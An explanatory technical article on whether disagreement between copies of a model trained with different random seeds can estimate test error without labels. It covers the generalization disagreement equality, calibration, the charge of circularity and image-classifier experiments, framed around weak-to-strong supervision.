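# Seed disagreement as an error estimate for strong students trained on the same weak labels

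## What does disagreement between two copies of a student measure?

Seed disagreement is the share of test questions that two models answer differently when their training differed only in the random seed. The seed is the number that starts a computer's pseudo-random number generator. Training a neural network uses this generator at several points, so two runs with different seeds produce slightly different models. Measuring seed disagreement requires only the two models and a set of questions, whereas measuring the error rate also requires correct answers, which are often expensive or missing.

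*Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) proposed estimating a network's test error by training it twice and counting how often the two copies disagree on unlabelled test data. On image-recognition tasks with correct training labels, the disagreement rate was close to the test error. The estimate would be most useful where nobody can supply correct answers, such as when a capable model is trained on the judgements of a less capable model or person. Some of the training labels are then wrong, and every copy of the capable model learns from the same wrong labels.

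### The weak-to-strong setting

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) built an experimental version of this case, using a small language model in place of the human supervisor. They were thinking of future models that surpass human ability and produce work people could not reliably check, such as a million lines of complicated code.

For language tasks, the researchers split a dataset with known correct answers in half. They fine-tune a small pretrained model, the weak supervisor, on the first half, using the correct answers. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a language model learns from a very large body of text, and fine-tuning is the short second stage that adapts it to one task. The supervisor then answers the questions in the second half, and its answers, right or wrong, become the weak labels for training a much larger pretrained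 model, the strong student. The study used 22 language benchmarks, all converted to two-answer questions, and the labels were the probabilities the supervisor assigned to each answer. In a second task, chess puzzles, each label was only the supervisor's preferred move.

Burns and colleagues found that students mostly did better than their supervisors, whose error rates they would have matched if they had merely learned to imitate. With a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, a GPT-4 student typically recovered about half of the gap between the supervisor's accuracy on language tasks and the accuracy GPT-4 reaches when trained on correct labels. The student has already learned a great deal in pretraining, and the weak labels may do little more than indicate which task to perform. Knowing the supervisor's error rate is therefore not enough to know the student's.

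Burns and colleagues could score their students because they had kept the correct answers. A real supervisor of a superhuman model would not have these answers, so an error estimate for strong students has to work without them. On the language tasks, stopping training at the point of highest true accuracy recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, but the researchers did not count this as a valid method because it uses the correct answers.

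### What a new seed changes

When a text classifier starts from pretrained weights, most of its starting weights are the same in every run. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) varied only the random seed when fine-tuning BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters. They kept the pretrained weights and the training settings, such as the learning rate, fixed. The seed set the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the new output layer, which turns the model's internal state into a choice of class and holds 0.0006% of the parameters. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) identifies the same two sources of randomness, initial weights and batch order, for more recent language models.

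The random draws of starting weights and data order can have a large effect on accuracy. Dodge and colleagues ran 625 combinations of the two on RTE, a small dataset that asks whether one sentence implies another. The standard deviation of validation accuracy was 6.9 percentage points. With one of the two draws held fixed, it was still 6.6 or 6.7 points, so neither draw was the main source of the spread. Part of the spread came from runs in which training failed and the model did little better than always giving the most common answer.

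Copies of a weakly supervised student share the pretrained weights, the training questions, the weak labels and the training recipe, and differ only in the seed. How much two copies can differ after training depends on the recipe. In their language experiments, Burns and colleagues initialized the output layer with the weights the pretrained model already used to predict the characters 0 and 1, rather than at random. A new seed therefore changes only the order of the data and perhaps minor sources of randomness such as dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

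### Four rates, only two of them observable

Let A and B be two copies, and let each test question have one correct answer. Four rates describe how the copies stand to the truth, to the supervisor and to each other:

- The true error of a copy is the share of questions on which its answer differs from the correct answer.
- Seed disagreement is the share on which A and B give different answers.
- Student-supervisor disagreement is the share on which a copy's answer differs from the weak supervisor's.
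- The rate of shared errors is the share on which A and B give the same wrong answer.

Seed disagreement and student-supervisor disagreement can both be measured without correct answers, but student-supervisor disagreement can make a perfect student look worse than one that copies the supervisor's mistakes. If the supervisor is wrong on 30 questions out of 100, a student that copies every answer disagrees with it on none and gets 30 wrong, while a student that answers everything correctly disagrees with it on 30.

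Seed disagreement avoids that problem, but on its own it constrains the error only loosely. Suppose two copies, A and B, each have true error *e*. Whenever they differ, at least one of them is wrong, so they can disagree on at most a fraction 2*e* of the questions. They reach that maximum if they never err on the same question, which is possible as long as *e* is at most one half. If they give the same wrong answers to the same questions, they never disagree. Seed disagreement can therefore lie anywhere from 0 to 2*e*, as Jiang and Baek (2022) also explain in *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement*.

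Equal accuracy doesn't determine how often two copies disagree. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, illustrate this with two fine-tuned copies that are each right on 60% of the questions but give the same answer on only 20%. Each copy has an error rate *e* of 40%, and they disagree on 80% of the questions, which is the maximum possible, 2*e*.

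### The accounting for a pair

Sorting the test questions by how each copy did on them accounts exactly for the gap between error and disagreement. The average error below is the mean of the two copies' true errors, so a question that only one copy gets wrong counts half.

| Outcome for the two copies | Share of questions | Contribution to average error | Contribution to seed disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
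| Both right | R | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly one right | X | X/2 | X |
| Both wrong, same answer | S | S | 0 |
| Both wrong, different answers | W | W | W |

Adding up the columns gives

average error = X/2 + S + W

seed disagreement = X + W

and, by subtraction,

average error − seed disagreement = S − X/2.

Questions on which the copies give two different wrong answers add equally to their average error rate and their disagreement rate, so they cancel when we subtract disagreement from error. The difference is the rate of shared errors minus half the rate at which exactly one copy is right. Seed disagreement therefore underestimates error when this difference is positive and overestimates it when the difference is negative.

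The condition for equality, S = X/2, has a plain reading. Pick one of the two copies at random, and look only at the questions it gets wrong. Its partner is right on a share *r* of them and repeats the same wrong answer on a share *q*. Then X/2 equals *r* times the average error, S equals *q* times the average error, and the accounting becomes

seed disagreement = average error × (1 + *r* − *q*).

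The two rates are equal only when *r* = *q*, that is, when a wrong copy's partner is as likely to be right as to repeat the mistake. The arithmetic alone doesn't guarantee this. Jiang and colleagues derived the equality of expected disagreement and expected error, which they call the generalization disagreement equality (GDE), from a calibration condition on the whole population of copies that a recipe can produce.

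*Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles* (Kuncheva and Whitaker, 2003) describes a pair of classifiers by a table of right and wrong outcomes. From this table, "disagreement" is the share of questions on which one classifier is right and the other wrong, and "double fault" is the share on which both are wrong. The average error of the two classifiers equals the double fault plus half the disagreement. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Kim, 2026) uses this identity in an audit of voting among 30 language models.

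With more than two possible answers, Kuncheva and Whitaker's disagreement can differ from seed disagreement because it leaves out questions on which the copies give different wrong answers. Computing it then also requires the correct answers. For yes/no questions the two measures are the same, since there is only one way to be wrong. Viallard, Germain and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Bounding Majority Vote Learning Algorithms*, state the yes/no identity for averages over all pairs from a population of classifiers, and credit it to Lacasse and colleagues. The identity implies that disagreement is at least as large as the average error only if the copies are both wrong at most half as often as they disagree.

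### Two tables with the same disagreement

Take a test of 100 yes/no questions and two pairs of copies.

| Pair | Both right | Exactly one right | Both wrong | Average error | Seed disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85–10–5 | 85 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 75–10–15 | 75 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 10 |

In the 85–10–5 pair, the average copy gets 10 questions wrong and shares 5 of those errors with its partner, so the disagreement rate equals the average error rate. In the 75–10–15 pair, the average copy shares 15 of its 20 errors, so the disagreement rate is only half the average error rate.

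An observer without the correct answers cannot tell the pairs apart. In both cases the copies differ on 10 questions and agree on 90, and the observer cannot see which of those 90 shared answers are wrong. A disagreement of 10 alone is compatible with an average error anywhere from 5, if every shared answer is right, to 95, if every shared answer is wrong. Any narrower estimate requires an assumption about how often copies are wrong together.

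GDE requires a good deal of overlap between the two copies' mistakes, and it fails if the overlap is too small or too large. If two copies with 10% error each made their mistakes independently, they would both be wrong on only 1 question in 100 and would disagree on 18, so disagreement would overstate the error by nearly a factor of two. The 85–10–5 pair has five times as many joint errors as chance would produce.

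Disagreement between two real copies can be higher or lower than their error, even when the labels are correct. Zhou and colleagues report averages for five seeds of RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT. On the yes/no reading questions of BoolQ, these averages imply that two seeds are both right about 82% of the time, disagree 5% of the time and are both wrong 12% of the time, for an average error of 15%. On COPA, a task with two candidate answers per question, the same calculation gives 57% both right, 32% disagreeing and 11% both wrong, so disagreement exceeds error by almost 6 points.

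Training on weak labels could make the two copies' errors overlap too much. Jiang and Baek note that two networks trained on the same data might be expected to learn similar things and make similar errors, which would push disagreement below error. The effect was slight in their image experiments, which used correct labels. A weak supervisor's mistakes are a stronger common cause, because training pushes both copies towards the same wrong answers. In the 85–10–5 pair, for example, the supervisor might have a habitual mistake that affects 10 of the 85 questions both copies would otherwise get right. If both copies learn that mistake, those 10 questions move from "both right" to "both wrong", which gives the 75–10–15 pair, with twice the error and the same disagreement.

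A strong student may also not learn such a habit, since students often outperform their supervisors. If only one copy learns it, the disagreement rises. Which of the two tables do weakly supervised students resemble?

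## Why does calibration make disagreement equal error?

Jiang and colleagues derive GDE from a calibration condition on the whole set of copies that a training recipe could produce. It requires that answers given by 80% of the copies be right 80% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage.

### The ensemble as a distribution of answers

An ensemble here is the set of copies produced by running one training recipe very many times, each time with a new seed. Its output for a question is the share of copies that give each answer, such as 80% "yes" and 20% "no". The share that gives answer k is h_k, which is also the probability that the next copy trained with the recipe will give that answer. The shares for one question add up to 1.

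The ensemble here records the share of copies that give each answer. Each copy counts only through its final answer, so a copy that puts 51% on "yes" counts the same as one that puts 99% on it. Machine-learning papers also often use "ensemble" for a committee that returns a single answer, by majority vote or by averaging its members' probabilities. GDE concerns the error of the average copy, which can be very different from the error of a majority vote. If, on every question, 80% of the copies are right, a majority vote makes no mistakes, but the average copy is wrong on 20% of the questions.

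### Two versions of calibration

From here on, *q* is a confidence level (a share of the copies), no longer the rate at which a partner repeats a mistake.

Class-wise calibration is the stricter of the two conditions that Jiang and colleagues define. It holds if, for every answer k and every confidence level *q*,

P(k is correct, given that h_k = *q*) = *q*.

In an image-recognition test, for instance, 30% of the pictures that exactly 30% of the copies label "cat" must actually show cats. The same must hold for every other class and at every level of confidence.

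Class-aggregated calibration pools the classes. One collects every pair of a question and an answer in which the answer has confidence *q*, whatever the answer is, and requires a share *q* of these pairs to be correct:

Σ_k P(k is correct and h_k = *q*) / Σ_k P(h_k = *q*) = *q*.

A question can enter the same pool more than once. If half the copies label a picture "cat" and half label it "dog", the picture contributes two pairs to the pool at *q* = 0.5, and at most one of them can be correct. Class-wise calibration implies pooled calibration, because merging groups that are each correct at rate *q* gives a group that is correct at rate *q*. The converse fails, because overconfidence in "cat" answers and underconfidence in "dog" answers could cancel out in the pool. In their image experiments, Jiang and colleagues found that individual classes were less well calibrated than the pool.

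Most work on calibration uses a different condition, which covers only the most popular answer to each question. This condition isn't enough here when there are more than two possible answers, because a randomly chosen copy may give a less popular answer.

### The theorem and its proof for yes/no questions

Jiang and colleagues prove that GDE holds on any distribution of questions where the ensemble satisfies class-aggregated calibration. Their proof for two answers uses the class-wise condition and takes a few lines of arithmetic. They consider only the questions to which a share *q* of the copies answers "yes", and draw two copies independently.

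1. The copies disagree if one says "yes" and the other says "no". This can happen in two ways, each with probability *q*(1 − *q*), so the expected disagreement is 2*q*(1 − *q*).
2. By calibration, "yes" is correct on a share *q* of these questions. A random copy gets such a question wrong if it says "no", which has probability 1 − *q*. The contribution to the error is *q*(1 − *q*).
3. On the remaining share, 1 − *q*, the correct answer is "no". A random copy gets such a question wrong if it says "yes", which has probability *q*. The contribution is (1 − *q*)*q*.
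4. The expected error is therefore also 2*q*(1 − *q*).

Every question belongs to exactly one such group. Disagreement and error are equal within each group, so they are equal over the whole test.

At *q* = 0.8, disagreement is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. The error is 0.2 on the four fifths of questions where "yes" is correct and 0.8 on the other fifth, which gives 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. The accounting for a pair of copies gives the same result:

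| Correct answer | Share of questions | Both right | Exactly one right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.80 | 0.512 | 0.256 | 0.032 |
| No | 0.20 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.128 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.520 | 0.320 | 0.160 |

The two copies are both wrong on 0.16 of the questions, and exactly one is right on 0.32. Disagreement equals error because the first figure is half the second. Four fifths of the shared errors come from questions where most copies answer "yes" but the correct answer is "no". Without those questions, disagreement would exceed error.

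The proof uses calibration only in steps 2 and 3, to fix how often each answer is correct. Within the group, the correct answer is "yes" as often as a random copy outputs "yes". A random copy therefore disagrees with the correct answer as often as it disagrees with another copy. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, had already observed this equality for networks trained on separate datasets, and they describe it similarly, with a second network's answer standing in for the correct label.

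At *q* = 1, calibration requires that any answer all copies agree on be correct, so a calibrated ensemble makes no unanimous mistakes.

### The size of the gap without calibration

A general formula for the gap follows from expressions for error and disagreement that Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, derive. Let p_k be the probability that k is the correct answer to a question. If the question has one settled answer, p_k is 1 for that answer and 0 for the rest. Two random copies both answer k with probability h_k², so they agree with probability Σ_k h_k². A random copy is right with probability Σ_k h_k p_k. Subtracting each from 1 gives the disagreement and the error, and therefore

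error − disagreement = average over questions of Σ_k h_k(h_k − p_k).

The difference h_k − p_k is the ensemble's overconfidence in answer k, and the formula weights it by how popular the answer is. Disagreement therefore underestimates error when the ensemble is overconfident in popular answers.

Kirsch and Gal give an example with two answers, A and B, in which A is correct with probability 0.7 but has a confidence of only 0.2. A random copy is right with probability 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38, so the error is 0.62. Disagreement is 0.32, the same as in the calibrated group at *q* = 0.8, because disagreement depends only on how the copies split. The formula gives the difference between error and disagreement as 0.2 × (−0.5) + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.30.

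The theorem for any number of answers also follows from this formula. Each question-answer pair with confidence *q* contributes *q*(*q* − p_k) to the gap. Class-aggregated calibration makes the average of p_k over these pairs equal to *q*, so their contributions add up to zero. This is true for every *q*, so the whole gap is zero.

Disagreement can differ from error even if the most popular answer is calibrated. Suppose the copies split 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 among three answers on every question in a group, and those answers are correct with probabilities 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The most popular answer is calibrated, but error is 0.52 and disagreement is 0.54.

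Chen, Lukasik and colleagues (2023), in *It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off*, connect the same result to bias and variance, the two parts into which statisticians divide squared error. Write each answer as a list of zeros with a 1 in the position of the chosen option. The variance of the copies' answers around their average is then the disagreement rate, and a copy's expected squared error is twice its error rate. Squared error is the sum of squared bias and variance, so

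error − disagreement = (squared bias − variance) / 2,

with both terms averaged over the questions. GDE holds when the two are equal. A mistake that every copy makes consists entirely of bias, and comparing copies can reveal only variance.

### Why "easy or coin-flip" questions are not the explanation

The equality also has a simpler explanation that doesn't assume calibration. Suppose every question is either so easy that all copies get it right, or so hard that each copy picks one of the K possible answers at random. On an easy question, error and disagreement are both 0. On a hard one, both are (K − 1)/K, because a random guess has a 1/K chance of matching another copy's guess and the same chance of matching the correct answer. Disagreement would then equal error on every question.

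Nakkiran and Bansal rejected this account. If it were true, the share of copies that get a question wrong would always be either 0 or (K − 1)/K. The shares in their experiments didn't cluster at these two values, and Jiang and colleagues report the same for their ensembles.

For yes/no questions, simple algebra shows how little room there is for equality on individual questions. If a share *a* of the copies is right on a question, the error is 1 − *a* and the disagreement is 2*a*(1 − *a*), so

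error − disagreement = (1 − *a*)(1 − 2*a*).

Disagreement equals the error rate on a question only if *a* is 1, meaning every copy is right, or one half, meaning half of them are. Otherwise, disagreement is higher than the error rate when most copies are right and lower when most are wrong.

In the calibrated group at *q* = 0.8, error minus disagreement is −0.12 on the questions that 80% of the copies get right and +0.48 on those that only 20% get right. Calibration makes the first kind four times as common as the second, so the differences cancel across the group. Disagreement on a single question therefore isn't the probability of a wrong answer to that question, even when GDE holds exactly for the test as a whole.

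Unanimous mistakes are especially hard to offset. A question that every copy gets wrong adds 1 to the sum of these differences. A yes/no question can subtract at most 1/8, which happens when three quarters of the copies are right, so it takes at least eight such questions to offset one unanimous mistake.

### How far a departure from calibration can push the two apart

Real ensembles are never perfectly calibrated. To measure the departure, Jiang and colleagues define the class-aggregated calibration error (CACE), which adds up the deviations at all confidence levels without regard to sign:

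CACE = ∫ | Σ_k P(k is correct and h_k = *q*) − *q* Σ_k P(h_k = *q*) | d*q*, where *q* runs from 0 to 1.

In practice, they sort the question-answer pairs into ten bins by confidence. For each bin they take the absolute difference between the share of correct pairs and the average confidence, multiply it by the number of pairs in the bin, and divide by the number of questions. The sum over the bins is the estimate of CACE. They prove that

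|expected disagreement − expected error| ≤ CACE.

The bound is loose for two reasons. First, CACE adds overconfidence at one level to underconfidence at another, whereas the two can cancel in the actual gap. Second, the proof drops the weight 1 − *q* that multiplies the deviation at level *q* in the exact expression. Jiang and colleagues mention that keeping this weight would tighten the bound but make the measure less intuitive.

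One can always halve the bound. For every question, the confidences and the probabilities of being correct each sum to 1, so the signed deviations sum to zero over all levels. Replacing the weight 1 − *q* with ½ − *q* therefore leaves the gap unchanged. The new weight is at most ½ in absolute value, so the gap is at most CACE/2. An ensemble reaches this bound when all copies give the same wrong answer to every question. Its error is then 1, its disagreement is 0, and its CACE is 2, which Kirsch and Gal show is the maximum.

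CACE also has no sign, so you can't tell from a large value whether disagreement is too high or too low. Estimates from only a few copies are unreliable because few confidence values are possible. With two copies, the only possible values are 0, ½ and 1.

### Equality without calibration

Calibration is sufficient for GDE but not necessary. Jiang and colleagues prove this with a yes/no test in which 10% of the copies say "yes" to each question in the first half and 20% say "yes" to each question in the second. Disagreement is 0.18 on the first half and 0.32 on the second, or 0.25 overall. If the ensemble were calibrated, "yes" would be correct on 10% of the first half and 20% of the second. Suppose instead that "yes" is correct on 25% of the first half and none of the second. Error is then 0.30 on the first half and 0.20 on the second, which also averages 0.25, so GDE holds even though the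 ensemble is not calibrated.

| Share of copies saying "yes" | "Yes" is correct on | Error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 20% | 0% | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Both halves together | 12.5% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Neither half is calibrated, and within each half disagreement differs from error by 0.12. The two differences have opposite signs and cancel, so GDE holds exactly for the whole test. CACE is 0.35, although the gap it bounds is zero. Infinitely many other pairs of percentages would also make disagreement equal error. A match between the two therefore does not prove calibration, and it may disappear if the same questions are mixed in different proportions.

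Disagreement can also rank models well when it estimates their error poorly. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of methods for predicting accuracy on data unlike the training data, compared agreement with true accuracy on two collections of shifted images, ImageNet-R and RxRx1. Calibration was much worse on RxRx1, yet the rank correlation was higher (0.979 against 0.926). Ranking only requires disagreement to rise and fall with error. If every model's error were exactly twice its disagreement, the ranking would be perfect, but every estimate would be half the true value.

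### An average over seeds, from any source of randomness

The GDE theorem equates two expectations, the average disagreement over all pairs of copies and the average error over all copies, and any one pair may depart from these averages. Jiang and colleagues found in experiments that single pairs usually came close, which the theorem doesn't explain. In their conference slides, they list why single pairs do so well as an open question, along with why ensembles of networks are calibrated at all.

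They do offer a partial result about the spread. Suppose GDE holds and no pair disagrees on more than κ times the sum of its two error rates, where κ lies between ½ and 1. Then

variance of disagreement ≤ 2κ² × variance of error + (4κ² − 1) × (expected error)².

When κ = ½, the last term vanishes, so disagreement varies little if error varies little. κ = 1 holds for every pair of classifiers, but it makes the bound almost useless, since an expected error of 0.3 then allows a standard deviation above 0.5. Jiang and colleagues infer from their measurements that real networks lie between these extremes.

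The size of the test set matters too. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets and Distributions* (2023) proves that class-wise calibration makes accuracy on a finite test set vary from run to run, even though performance over the whole distribution of questions hardly changes. If a share *q* of the copies answers "yes" to a yes/no question, the variance of a random copy's correctness is *q*(1 − *q*), half the disagreement. On a test of 1,000 questions with *q* = 0.8, accuracy has a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points if correctness varies independently across questions.

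The theorem holds for any source of randomness. The copies may differ in their starting weights, in the order of their training examples or in the examples themselves. The test questions don't have to resemble the training questions either. But all of these choices can affect whether the ensemble is calibrated on the test questions, which the theorem requires.

If training has no randomness, every copy of the model is identical, so disagreement is zero and every answer has a confidence of 0 or 1. Such an ensemble is calibrated only if it makes no errors. More generally, calibration requires that changing the seed produce as much disagreement as there is error. This is a lot to require of the fine-tuning setup of Burns and colleagues, where a new seed changes little more than the order of the data.

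### Disagreement as the ensemble's own predicted error

Kirsch and Gal restate the theorem in a way that makes it much less surprising. Suppose someone without the correct answers treats each share h_k as the probability that answer k is correct. A copy that answers k is then wrong with probability 1 − h_k, and the expected error of a random copy is Σ_k h_k(1 − h_k), which is the disagreement rate. Disagreement, as Jiang and colleagues define it, is therefore the ensemble's predicted error, the error rate it would have if its confidence were right.

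The second copy is not essential. Jiang and colleagues also note that the theorem applies to any model that outputs probabilities. If a single network assigns 0.8 to "yes" and draws its answers at random from its own probabilities, its predicted error is 0.32. This prediction is correct on average if the network is calibrated. Training several copies is one way to get these probabilities.

The restatement also leads to a shorter proof. For a random question, let *S* be the share of copies that answer correctly, and let *T* be the share that give the same answer as a randomly chosen copy. The average of *S* is the expected accuracy, and the average of *T* is the expected agreement. Class-aggregated calibration means that *S* and *T* have the same distribution, so their averages are equal, which proves the theorem. GDE requires only equal averages, which can occur even when the distributions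 differ, as in the example with confidences of 0.1 and 0.2. Kirsch and Gal conclude that class-aggregated calibration is such a strong assumption that the equality follows almost immediately.

### The charge of circularity

Their main objection is that measuring CACE requires the correct answers to the questions of interest, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary. Disagreement is a trustworthy estimate of error if CACE is small on those questions, but anyone who has the answers needed to check this can compute the error directly.

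Measuring calibration on other questions that have correct answers avoids the circularity only if calibration carries over to the questions of interest. *Laws of Learning Dynamics and the Core of Learners* (2026) points out that calibration is relative to a data distribution and need not hold on part of it. For example, the yes/no group at *q* = 0.8 is calibrated as a whole, but on the 20% of its questions where the answer is "no", the copies are wrong 80% of the time and disagree only 32% of the time. In an image recognition experiment, Kirsch and Gal also found that calibration was worse on images with more disagreement, even when the images came from the same source as the training data.

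Using the copies' answers more cleverly cannot remove the difficulty. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for groups of AI judges that give numerical scores, using squared error as the measure. Identifying an error that all the judges share requires either an external reference or an additional assumption about how the errors arise. The argument for GDE uses calibration as that additional assumption.

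Jiang and colleagues accept the logical point. After reading a preprint of Kirsch and Gal's note, they added a caveat to the final version of their paper that, without prior knowledge that calibration holds, one would need labelled test data to check it, which would defeat the purpose. They reply that it seems possible to assume calibration when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. This makes the equality an empirical regularity that researchers have checked on some tasks and then rely on in similar ones. This approach isn't circular and can save a great deal of labelling, but its reliability depends on how similar the tasks are. Neither paper explains why ensembles of networks should be calibrated.

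The presumption requires "the same distribution" to mean the same distribution of questions together with their labels. Calibration compares the copies' confidence with the correct answers, but the copies learn only from the training labels. In an ordinary image benchmark, the training and test labels come from the same process, so a network that learns the distribution of the training labels also learns the distribution of the correct answers.

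An experiment by Nakkiran and Bansal shows that a network's answers can follow its training labels rather than the truth, even when the test data come from the same source as the training data. They sorted a standard set of small photographs into animals and objects, then changed the label of 30% of the cats in the training set from "animal" to "object". A network trained until it fitted these labels exactly called roughly 30% of the cats in the test set objects, while it classified the other animals largely as before.

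How closely a network's answers follow the labels depends on how it is trained. In a related experiment with false labels, Nakkiran and Bansal found that as a network trained longer, it fitted more of the label errors in the training set and reproduced more of them on test images. They don't expect a network that stops training early to match the label distribution in the same way. So even with correct labels, the assumption of calibration is based on experience with particular ways of training.

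Using a weak supervisor changes the source of the labels but not the source of the questions. A strong student's test questions can therefore come from the same distribution as its training questions, but that is no reason to presume that copies of the student trained with different seeds are calibrated to the truth.

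## How well does the equality hold when the labels are correct?

The main experiments with correct labels date from 2020 to 2022 and use image classifiers. They differ in what the two copies share, which considerably affects how well the equality holds.

### Pairs trained on separate data

In 2020, Nakkiran and Bansal trained two classifiers with the same architecture and settings on training sets that had no examples in common, then compared them on test data. They conjectured that a classifier's test accuracy is close to the rate at which it agrees with the other classifier, and called this the agreement property. It is GDE stated in terms of accuracy and agreement, with the training data as a source of randomness.

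Nakkiran and Bansal found that agreement between two classifiers was close to their accuracy. This is surprising because two classifiers that are each right half the time on a ten-class problem could agree much more or less often than that. They would agree on only 28% of the questions if they made their mistakes independently and spread them evenly over the nine wrong classes, and on far more than half if they had learned much the same things.

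Nakkiran and Bansal tested ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small colour photographs with 10 and 100 classes. Agreement followed accuracy as they varied the number of training images, even for classifiers with high error. They found roughly the same for decision trees on 92 small classification tasks, averaging each result over 100 random splits of the data. Agreement was also close to accuracy for kernel methods, which classify an example by its similarity to the training examples, though Nakkiran and Bansal acknowledge slight deviations. They add that agreement matches accuracy less closely on data unlike the training data.

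The kernel results depend entirely on the separate training sets, because kernel regression has no random step and two runs on the same examples never disagree. A new seed does give a different neural network classifier, but it is not obvious that the classifier is different enough for the equality to hold.

### The same data with a new seed

Jiang and colleagues tested this in 2021. They trained ResNet18 under many combinations of width, learning rate, weight decay, batch size and data augmentation (random changes to the training images), stopping when a network classified all its training images correctly. For each combination they trained two copies. In one version the copies differed only in their initial weights, and in another only in the order of the training images. For comparison, they also trained pairs on non-overlapping halves of the data.

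The error was typically between 0.9 and 1.0 times the disagreement when the copies had separate data, and between 1.0 and 1.3 times when they shared the data. The pattern was similar on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs.

A second set of runs gives more precise figures. Jiang and colleagues fixed one combination of settings and trained 100 copies for each source of randomness, using 10,000 training images.

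| Dataset | What differs between copies | Error | Disagreement | Disagreement ÷ error | CACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Training data | 0.341 | 0.354 | 1.04 | 0.049 |
| CIFAR-10 | Training data and initial weights | 0.336 | 0.348 | 1.04 | 0.044 |
| CIFAR-10 | Initial weights | 0.337 | 0.307 | 0.91 | 0.098 |
| CIFAR-10 | Data order | 0.335 | 0.302 | 0.90 | 0.101 |
| CIFAR-100 | Training data | 0.682 | 0.698 | 1.02 | 0.135 |
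| CIFAR-100 | Training data and initial weights | 0.679 | 0.695 | 1.02 | 0.130 |
| CIFAR-100 | Initial weights | 0.681 | 0.595 | 0.87 | 0.382 |
| CIFAR-100 | Data order | 0.679 | 0.588 | 0.87 | 0.393 |

The error hardly changes from row to row within a dataset, but the disagreement does. The disagreement is slightly above the error with separate data and 9 to 13% below it with shared data. Varying the initial weights as well as the data does not increase the disagreement further, so the training images that the copies share probably cause the drop.

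A ratio of 0.91 means that when one copy is wrong, the other is 9 percentage points more likely to make the same mistake than to be right. On CIFAR-100 the difference is 13 points. When the copies are trained on separate data, the other copy is slightly more likely to be right than to make the same mistake.

CACE is two to three times as large for copies that share their data as for copies that don't, so it rises and falls with the gap. It is roughly three to nine times as large as the gap it bounds. Estimates from fewer copies are higher. For the CIFAR-10 copies with different initial weights, CACE is 0.098 with 100 copies, 0.278 with five and 0.450 with two.

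### Why shared training data can only lower disagreement

The change should go in the same direction on other datasets. Let h_k now be the share of copies trained on one particular training set that give answer k to a question. Two copies trained on that set agree with probability Σ_k h_k². Two copies with independently drawn training sets agree with probability Σ_k (average of h_k)², where the average runs over the possible training sets. The average of a square is never smaller than the square of the average, so copies that share their data agree at least as often, averaged over training sets, as copies that do not.

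Copies trained on shared data have the same expected error as copies trained on separate data, because each copy still comes from a randomly drawn training set and a random seed. If disagreement equals error for copies with separate data, then disagreement between copies with shared data must on average be equal to or lower than their error. For example, if a training set happens to contain few photographs of cats seen from behind, every copy trained on it may misjudge such photographs. Changing the seed does not reveal this mistake, but comparison with a copy trained on other photographs might.

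The argument does not determine how large the effect is. In the image experiments, it was small enough that Jiang and colleagues said the equality held approximately.

### When one pair is enough

The figures in the table are averages over many copies, but the method is appealing in practice because it needs only two. To test how well a single pair estimates error, Jiang and colleagues divided the difference between error and disagreement by the mean of the two, then averaged the result over training settings. In the CIFAR-10 runs with different initial weights and no data augmentation, this deviation was 0.112 with one pair per setting and 0.034 with the average of four pairs.

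However, the extra pairs barely improved the correlation between disagreement and error. If the errors of two settings are far enough apart, a deviation of about 11% doesn't change their order, but an estimate of the error itself is still off by that much.

Ranking settings is harder when their errors are close. Jiang and colleagues report rank agreement as Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. For pairs that differed only in data order, tau was 0.81 across all CIFAR-10 settings, which means about 90% of comparisons between two settings came out in the right order. Some of these comparisons were easy because data augmentation lowers the error substantially and so separates the settings into two groups. Among the settings without augmentation, tau was 0.58, which means about 79% of comparisons came out in the right order.

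Extra pairs also remove only the random part of the deviation. Averaging four independent pairs would halve pure noise, from 0.112 to 0.056. The measured fall was steeper, so both measured figures must be rough, but they suggest that most of the deviation in those runs was noise. In the 100-copy runs, by the same measure, the deviation for copies with different initial weights is 0.093 on CIFAR-10 and 0.136 on CIFAR-100, and with so many copies very little of that can be noise. On CIFAR-100, the gap between disagreement and error was 0.087, while the standard deviation of disagreement was only 0.013. Almost any single pair would therefore have underestimated the error, and training more pairs would not have closed the gap.

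### Where the match loosens

The equality approximately held even when the networks were inaccurate. When they were trained on only 2,000 images from CIFAR-10, their error rose to between 0.5 and 0.6, but disagreement between copies trained on the same data stayed within roughly 30% of the error. More data sometimes made the match worse. Simple fully connected networks trained on all of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, deviated more from equality than the same kind trained on 2,000 digits.

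One explanation for such differences is that the copies learn different features. Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023), in *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, trained 20 ResNet18 networks on random 45,000-image subsets of CIFAR-10. They defined a feature as one of the main directions along which a network's last layer varies from image to image, and matched features across networks by their correlation. The networks learned different sets of features, and features that were common in the data were more likely to appear in many networks. The minimum rate at which two networks made errors in common rose with the number of features they shared.

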